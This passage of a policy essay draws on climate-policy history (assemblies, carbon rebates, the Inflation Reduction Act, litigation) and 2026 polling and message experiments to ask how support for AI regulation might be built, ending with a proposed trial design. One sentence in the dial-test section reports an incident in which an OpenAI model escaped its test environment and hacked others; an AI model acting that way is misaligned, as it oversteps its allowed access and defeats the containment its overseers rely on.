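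Scottish Government's *Scotland's Climate Assembly*, a research report on the process, asked members about assemblies at several points:

| Members who agreed that | Before | After drafting the proposals | After the government's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemblies are a good way to involve people in recommendations | 82% | 91% | 84% |
| The government should invest more in them | 72% | 83% | 84% |
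| They just let governments defend choices already made | 18% | 16% | 25% |

These are opinions about assemblies, so they don't show whether deliberation changed anyone's mind about climate change. The changes are also small. About 70 people answered the first two surveys, so the rise from 82% to 91% is about seven people, and only 51 answered the last one. There was no comparison group. People who give up seven weekends for an assembly probably already liked the idea. At the start, 82% of members approved of assemblies, compared with 63% of the Scottish public later.

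Nine members said they supported only a few of the recommendations. About half of them considered climate change an urgent problem, and most complained that the process had been unfair or the information unbalanced. Even after deliberation, then, some members accepted the danger but opposed most of the proposed remedies.

#### What became of the proposals

The government's 162-page reply, published in December 2021, referred to 230 existing strategies, plans and schemes. The government said it fully supported 37 of the 81 recommendations. But 27 of these already matched existing or planned policy, and researchers found that the government had clearly committed to doing more on only three of those that went further. It was exploring another 24 without promising anything. The proposals it would not take forward included eight on taxation, the subject on which members had disagreed most.

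A group of experts who had advised the assembly judged that the government's actions would broadly achieve what members wanted on seven recommendations. On another 53, they saw some progress, but too little or too late. The clearest effects on policy were support for a network of libraries that lend out household items, more woodland and peatland restoration, and climate topics in education. One member told ministers that the government's reply read like "a catalogue of policies that were already in train". According to the Scottish Government's report, only 22% of those surveyed after the reply were confident that the government would keep its commitments.

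The assembly also did little to involve the wider public. In a survey a month after it published its recommendations, 21% of Scots said they had heard of it, but about as many said they had heard of initiatives the pollsters had made up. France's climate convention had more influence on policy, with 20% of its recommendations implemented, according to LSE's *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*. But Giraudet and co-authors (2022) found that its members' consensus did not spread to the wider public.

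An assembly on AI would have the best chance of changing policy if the government promised beforehand to vote on each proposal or explain its refusal by a deadline. It would also have to work faster than Scotland's climate assembly, which took 13 months from its first meeting to the government's reply. An AI model that members had studied would be out of date by then.

### Rebates that few people noticed

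Economists have long hoped to make carbon taxes popular by giving the revenue back to households. Canada started doing this in four provinces in 2019. The tax made fuel more expensive, but by an official estimate 80% of households got back more than they paid. If people supported policies that benefit them, support for the tax should have risen.

Mildenberger and three co-authors (2022) surveyed the same Canadians five times between February 2019 and May 2020, before and after the first carbon-pricing rebates. Support for carbon pricing ended within two points of where it began in Ontario and rose by five points, to 32%, in Saskatchewan. Just after the payments, only 55% of people in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan correctly believed that they had received a rebate. On average, people in Saskatchewan estimated their rebate at 268 Canadian dollars, when it was 444.

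Telling people the size of their rebate did not change their support for the tax. Researchers randomly chose half of 605 people in the two provinces and showed each of them a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct rebate on it. Those who saw it became less likely to think that the rebate covered what the tax cost them, and the shift was concentrated among Conservatives. Perhaps the rebate looked small next to what they imagined they were paying at the pump.

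The same remedy worked slightly better in Switzerland, which returns part of its carbon tax as a discount on health insurance. After more than ten years of the discount, 85% of Swiss respondents did not know about it. Learning its size raised support for the existing tax (d = 0.2) but did not raise support for even a small increase. Swiss voters rejected a higher tax in 2021, one of several ballot defeats for carbon pricing listed by Fremstad and co-authors (2022).

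These experiments show the effect of learning about a rebate, which is not quite the same as the effect of receiving one. A mailed cheque might have worked better than a line on a tax form. Canada later switched to more direct payments, but its carbon tax still became a political liability. Katz-Rosene, a political scientist at the University of Ottawa, describes years of legal and political attacks on it. Mark Carney, whose party had introduced the tax, cancelled it as his first act as prime minister. The last rebate, in April 2025, was up to 456 dollars for a family of four, according to the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025).

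Some people who felt worse off were right. According to a later estimate for 2024–25, at least half of households were better off in only four of the eight provinces then covered.

The 2035 Initiative's *Rebate schemes haven't fixed the politics of carbon pricing* says carbon taxes are politically difficult because people see the cost now and the benefit comes much later. The benefit of AI safety rules is even harder to see, because it would be a catastrophe that did not happen. But the cost of an audit or an incident report falls on a few companies and voters would hardly notice it, so rules requiring them should be easier to defend than a fuel tax. A slowdown that made popular AI products scarcer or more expensive would not have that advantage.

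### The American climate law of 2022

Congress passed its largest climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022 without any Republican votes. The Senate split 50–50 and Vice President Kamala Harris broke the tie. The Waxman-Markey bill of 2009 won eight Republican votes in the House, but the Senate never voted on it. Persuading sceptical legislators therefore can't explain why the later bill succeeded.

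Several other things had changed. Waxman-Markey would have capped emissions and made polluters hold permits, which would have raised energy prices. The 2022 law mostly offered tax credits for buying or building clean technology. The cost of electricity from new large solar plants had fallen about 85% between 2010 and 2020, so the same subsidy could support more solar power, and many more companies had a business to protect. Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from a coal state, agreed to the law after negotiating concessions for oil and gas.

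Public opinion may still have mattered, but through people who were already sympathetic. The sharp rise in worry among Democrats gave their leaders a reason to use a narrow majority to pass climate policy. We can't tell from a single law how much each of these changes contributed. For example, we don't know whether Congress would have passed the same bill without cheap solar panels.

#### Why visible benefits did not save all of it

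Supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act hoped that factories and jobs would make the law hard to repeal, especially as most of the new investment went to Republican districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending energy tax credits. Nearly all of them voted that July for a law that ended the credits for electric cars and home solar panels and set short deadlines for new wind and solar farms.

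Republican voters do not seem to have demanded this. In a 2026 poll by Mildenberger, about 60% of Republicans supported a government programme to invest in solar and wind power, and mentioning climate change did not reduce their support, according to Kiowa County Press' *Poll*. But it is easy to support a programme in a poll, and few people base their vote on it.

Congress kept longer-lasting tax credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy, batteries and carbon capture. These technologies had supporters in both parties, and carbon capture also had support from the oil industry. An organized group with money at stake apparently protected a policy better than benefits spread across many voters. Lower costs also outlast a repeal, because ending a tax credit doesn't undo the advances that made solar panels cheap.

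Something similar could happen with AI if precautions became cheap or useful enough for companies to want them anyway. Tools that catch AI agents' mistakes already have a commercial use, so companies might keep them even if a law requiring them were repealed. A pause will never pay for itself. Rules would also need defenders with money at stake, such as auditors, insurers, or large developers that have already paid to comply. But such a coalition would closely resemble the regulatory capture that critics fear.

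California also changed the policy instead of persuading its opponents when it followed the vetoed SB 1047 with the milder SB 53. There is little sign that the companies and investors who fought SB 1047 had become more worried about catastrophe by then.

### Lawsuits and published documents

Exposing an industry's conduct is another way to get action without persuading people. Its biggest success was against tobacco. In 1998 the major cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 American states more than $200 billion over 25 years, restrict their advertising and open their internal files to the public. The states could point to smokers who were already ill and whose medical bills the states had paid.

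Climate lawyers have had less success. After journalists published Exxon's internal climate research in 2015, New York's attorney general investigated the company and sued it, alleging that it had misled investors about the cost of future climate rules. The company won at trial in 2019. The judge stressed that the case was about securities fraud and that the ruling did not absolve the company of contributing to climate change.

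Since 2017 dozens of American cities, counties and states have sued oil companies, many accusing the companies of deceiving the public. The two sides spent years arguing about whether state or federal courts should hear the cases. The Supreme Court let Honolulu's suit go ahead in January 2025, but judges dismissed others, including Baltimore's and New Jersey's. By the end of 2025 none of the suits had won damages at trial.

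They have helped to keep the documents in the news, and congressional committees obtained more of them. It is hard to tell how much this changed opinion, because the documents became public everywhere at once, leaving no comparison group. Republican worry about climate change has fallen since 2015, so the documents evidently did not win over many sceptics. They may have hardened opinion among people who already distrusted oil companies.

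Lawsuits against governments have sometimes changed policy directly. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions to 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government closed a coal plant early and narrowly met the target, partly because the pandemic lowered emissions. The case relied on the state's duty to protect its citizens, not on secret industry files. A Dutch court also ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45%, but an appeals court overturned the target in 2024.

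To win damages, a plaintiff usually must have suffered harm that a court can trace to a company. In an AI catastrophe, nobody would have such a claim until it was too late, though smaller accidents might give someone one sooner. Suits over false statements are more promising because they can be brought before a disaster. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If a company published a reassuring safety report that its own tests contradicted, the state could sue. Whether the evidence reached a court would depend on what the company had written down and whether an employee was willing to come forward.

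## Testing a reply on audiences concerned with AI

Climate research can suggest which replies to try, but someone has to test them on audiences concerned with AI, because a reply that works against an argument for climate delay may fail against its AI counterpart. A defender of climate science can say that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, while the typical AI researcher thinks human extinction is unlikely. Republicans and Democrats have been divided over climate change for decades but have only begun to take sides on AI. Most Americans already want AI rules, which leaves fewer people to persuade. The facts about AI also change so quickly that a text written in June may be out of date by August.

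### What Americans think in 2026

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults in late September, shortly after the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In polls from February to May by Pew Research Center, Blue Rose Research (2026) and YouGov (2026), between 57% and 71% said it was developing too fast.

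*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about 80% of adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so about competing with China.

The parties agree on some questions but not others. The next table combines results from three of these pollsters with those from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters by a group that favours regulation.

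| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, late May) | 71% | 66% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | 54% |
| American leadership in AI is important (Pew, June) | 34% | 54% |
| Mandatory standards are better than no regulation (AI Policy Institute, June) | 82% | 77% |
| The most powerful AI needs a guaranteed off switch (AI Policy Institute, June) | 88% | 83% |

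The gap between the parties on the pace of AI was 5 points in May and 22 in September. These figures come from different polls with different wording, so the gap may not have grown. But Trump came out against a slowdown in September, and party cues would widen the gap. It is still much smaller than the gap on federal climate action, which has never been below 51 points in Pew's surveys. The public doesn't yet clearly trust one party more on AI, since 39% of adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither to handle it well.

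Support also depends heavily on the wording. Across eight versions of the AI Policy Institute's question about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory standards. A pollster could therefore honestly show that the public supports a ban or that it doesn't, depending on the alternative offered.

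The same goes for China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April poll preferred stricter rules even if that meant giving up the lead. Jones's (2026) *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* describes a survey in which guardrails were also more popular than leading China, though a coalition of artists whose work AI threatens commissioned the survey. But RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that Americans care strongly about staying ahead. People can want both, and these polls don't show what they would think after hearing a good argument for either.

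### Which messages about AI change minds

The most informative experiment on support for AI rules is about the environment rather than catastrophe. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's environmental costs, its environmental benefits, or nothing. A Canadian government research council supported the work. Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100:

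| | Average without a text | Change after reading about costs | Change after reading about benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI is good for the environment | 8.5 | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| Support for more environmental regulation of AI companies | 41.7 | +5.4 | −4.2 |

As in the climate experiments, beliefs changed much more than support for policy. The changes in support could be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the direction of each effect and used one-sided tests, which gave p-values of 0.027 for the text about costs and 0.069 for the one about benefits. The more usual two-sided test would double these values, putting both above 0.05.

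#### Types of harm

In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults to find out which AI harms made people willing to act. Environmental damage scored 100 on the trial's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder's post on the forum LessWrong. The index ranks the harms but does not show how many more people each would move to act. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a request on Manifund for $52,750 to run such experiments, the group named the Joseph Rowntree Foundation among its recent donors, but the donors it named did not necessarily pay for this trial.

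Extinction also came last in an American test. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 people four messages at a time and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. The team works for organizations that want to mobilize the public. The test had no control group, so it shows which messages people preferred, not whether the messages changed anyone's views.

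Both tests were about getting people to act. Someone can support audits without wanting to sign a petition, and someone who objects to the cost of audits needs an answer about cost, regardless of which harm is most alarming.

#### Experts, executives and real incidents

In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 500 Americans. Participants estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or a similar loss of power, saw one of eleven arguments, and then estimated again. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising the estimates, possibly because it mentioned a 5% chance of extinction when the median participant had already said 11%.

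The company Engagious had focus groups of conservatives and liberals rate messages moment by moment in July and August. The first round's script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) calls the effect "sizable". But Engagious also changed other parts of the script, did not randomly assign people to the two versions, and does not report a sponsor or sample size.

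A real incident might reach people who distrust executives, though the story may matter more than whether it happened. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an earlier test in which the most compelling story, about a person harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent, was invented.

#### The race argument

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a 2018 experiment in which researchers gave Americans different articles about an AI arms race with China, including a nationalist one. The researchers concluded that warning people about the race requires explaining the policy trade-offs. This agrees with the finding that videos about how climate policies work raise support more than videos about the danger of climate change.

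Some conservative men in Engagious' groups worried that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, so they objected to acting alone. The groups also heard a script about AI's benefits for health, food and the economy, and did not believe many of its claims. None of this tests a reply to the race argument, because nobody randomly assigned people to hear one.

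### Baum's proposals from 2018

Baum's earlier paper compared doubt about AI with doubt about tobacco and climate change. His *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) suggests ways to prevent and correct false claims. He puts prevention first because misinformation is hard to correct once people believe it, as he explains in *October Newsletter*. His suggestions for prevention include educating prominent people who talk about superintelligence and making people's reputations suffer when they spread falsehoods. His suggestions for correction include building expert consensus and telling the public about it, warning people in advance, and explaining why a false claim is wrong.

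The AI experiments described here bear on only some of this. The poll by AI Impacts is a discouraging first test of citing experts, though it was small and the argument did not include a claim of consensus. In the first round, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument for AI risk, and 21 people lowered their estimate of the danger while only 7 raised it. In the main round, without counterarguments, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. So explaining an argument's supposed flaws can make it less persuasive, even when the argument is sound.

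Much larger studies have tested advance warnings on climate claims, with mixed results, but none of these AI experiments tested one. Surveys can't easily test the effects of damage to reputations or of educating prominent people. Researchers could instead compare how often public figures repeat a false claim after a private correction and without one.

Baum's proposals also depend on knowing which claims are false, so they don't suit "China will not slow down", which might be true.

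### A trial of one reply

One argument against regulating AI is that America would fall behind China. One reply, from Carnegie Endowment (2026), is that China has had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations for the past four years. A fair version of this reply would add that these rules mostly control what people see online and that China has not offered to slow down.

The trial could work like this:

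1. Randomly divide the participants into three groups.
2. Have two of the groups read the argument about China. One then reads the reply, and the other reads a neutral text of the same length, for example about how factories make computer chips.
3. Have the third group read only neutral texts.
4. Ask everyone how strongly they support independent audits, incident reports and a moratorium.
5. Ask the same questions a month later.

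Comparing the first two groups shows the reply's effect. The third group shows whether the argument had lowered support. Without it, researchers couldn't tell whether the reply had only restored lost support or had raised support above its starting level.

The questions have to name specific policies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks people whether "AI requires regulation", which is useful for comparing countries but would not distinguish support for incident reporting from support for a moratorium. The reply about Chinese rules is relevant to audits, but it is not evidence that China would join a pause. If the reply raises support for a moratorium as much as support for audits, it has probably made people more favorable to regulation in general rather than answered the argument.

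The researchers should also not rely on asking people how convincing the reply was. As a control, AI Impacts presented the claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production as if it were an argument that AI threatens humanity, and people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments.

#### How many people it needs

The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

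The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means the trial would detect a real effect of size d four times out of five. For d = 0.1, which adds at most about 4 supporters per 100 people, n is about 1,570 per group, or 4,710 people across three groups.

Some people won't come back after a month, and if a quarter drop out, each group has to start with about 2,100 people. The researchers also have to check that dropouts are equally common in every group, since a reply that annoyed opponents into leaving would seem to have persuaded them.

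The trial can need fewer people if it asks about policy support both before and after they read the texts. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.7, the number needed falls by about half, to 800 per group. But people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent.

Smaller trials can miss useful effects. Brodeur and colleagues had five groups averaging about 430 people. Comparing two groups of that size reliably detects only effects of about d = 0.19 or more.

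Even a successful trial will probably overstate the reply's effect in public, because participants have to read it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a chatbot's subtle persuasion over eight weeks changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation changed them by 0.36. The two chatbots also argued differently, so attention does not explain the whole difference. A trial would need about 13,600 people per group to detect an effect as small as 0.034.

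News during the month affects every group, so the comparison stays fair. But news may also make the reply false. If China offered in the third week to negotiate a limit, the test would measure a reply that nobody should use any more.

#### Checking that people can still recognize a good objection

A reply could raise support for audits by making people distrust everyone who criticizes regulation. To detect this, the researchers could ask participants to rate the strength of several objections from 0 to 10, half of them sound and half poor. Pairs on the same subject work best:

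| Sound objection | Poor objection |
|---|---|
| If America pauses alone, a less careful developer could take the lead. | China will not pause, so American companies should not report accidents. |
| An audit takes a bigger share of a small company's budget. | New York's RAISE Act will ruin tiny start-ups. |

The second poor objection ignores the law's exemption for small companies. The researchers would then subtract the average rating of the poor objections from that of the sound ones. Here are some invented results:

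| Group | Sound objections | Poor objections | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Reply A | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Reply B | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Reply B made people reject the largest number of poor objections, but it also made them reject sound ones, and they were no better at telling the two apart than people who read about computer chips. It would have looked like the best reply if the researchers had asked only about poor objections. Reply A is the one worth using, even if it raises support for audits slightly less.

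Ofcom's *Helping Users Assess Content Online* (2026) describes a similar measure, for which 6,000 British adults judged 10 true and 5 false posts. Arguments are harder to grade than posts, so people who worry about AI risk and people who don't should sort the objections before the trial and drop any they can't agree on. The list should also include good and bad arguments for regulation, to test whether the reply makes people believe every warning, which would be no better than making them dismiss every objection.

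### Legislators and AI researchers

A legislator may accept a reply and still vote the other way because of party leaders, donors or voters at home. It is therefore best to measure what legislators do, such as sponsoring a bill, rather than what they tell a researcher. The political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson measured legislators' votes this way in a 2008 experiment in New Mexico. They gave randomly chosen legislators a poll of their constituents on a spending proposal, and those legislators became more likely to vote as their constituents wanted.

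Recruiting enough legislators would be difficult, though. Even if all 535 members of Congress took part in a trial with two groups, it could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.24 or larger. State legislatures have more than 7,000 members, but most would probably not answer.

Evidence on what officials think about AI is easier to find than evidence on what changes their minds. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, before most of the events that now dominate the debate. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the campaign group ControlAI, with a team of three, persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. The group used warnings of catastrophe, which did badly with the British public. But there was no comparison group, and legislators who agree to a meeting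 may already be sympathetic.

AI researchers need different replies because they know more about some of the objections. A summary of how an audit works might help a voter, while a researcher who expects AI to solve the alignment problem will want to know how anyone would check its solution. Most AI researchers are not experts on China. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* shows that their knowledge of AI safety varies too, so one reply may not suit them all.

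Researchers have already run the same experiment on both audiences, but about a different subject. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), about 1,200 AI researchers and members of the public imagined that their company's AI model had subjective experience. Their support for the project depended on the safeguards described in the scenario they read and on whether they were AI researchers or members of the public.

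Recruiting enough AI researchers for a trial limited to them would be difficult. Even the 2,778 who answered the large 2023 survey would be too few to detect an effect of d = 0.1, because a trial with two groups would need about 3,140 people in total. A smaller study of AI researchers would still be useful before a trial on the public, because they can spot technical mistakes in a reply that most voters would miss.
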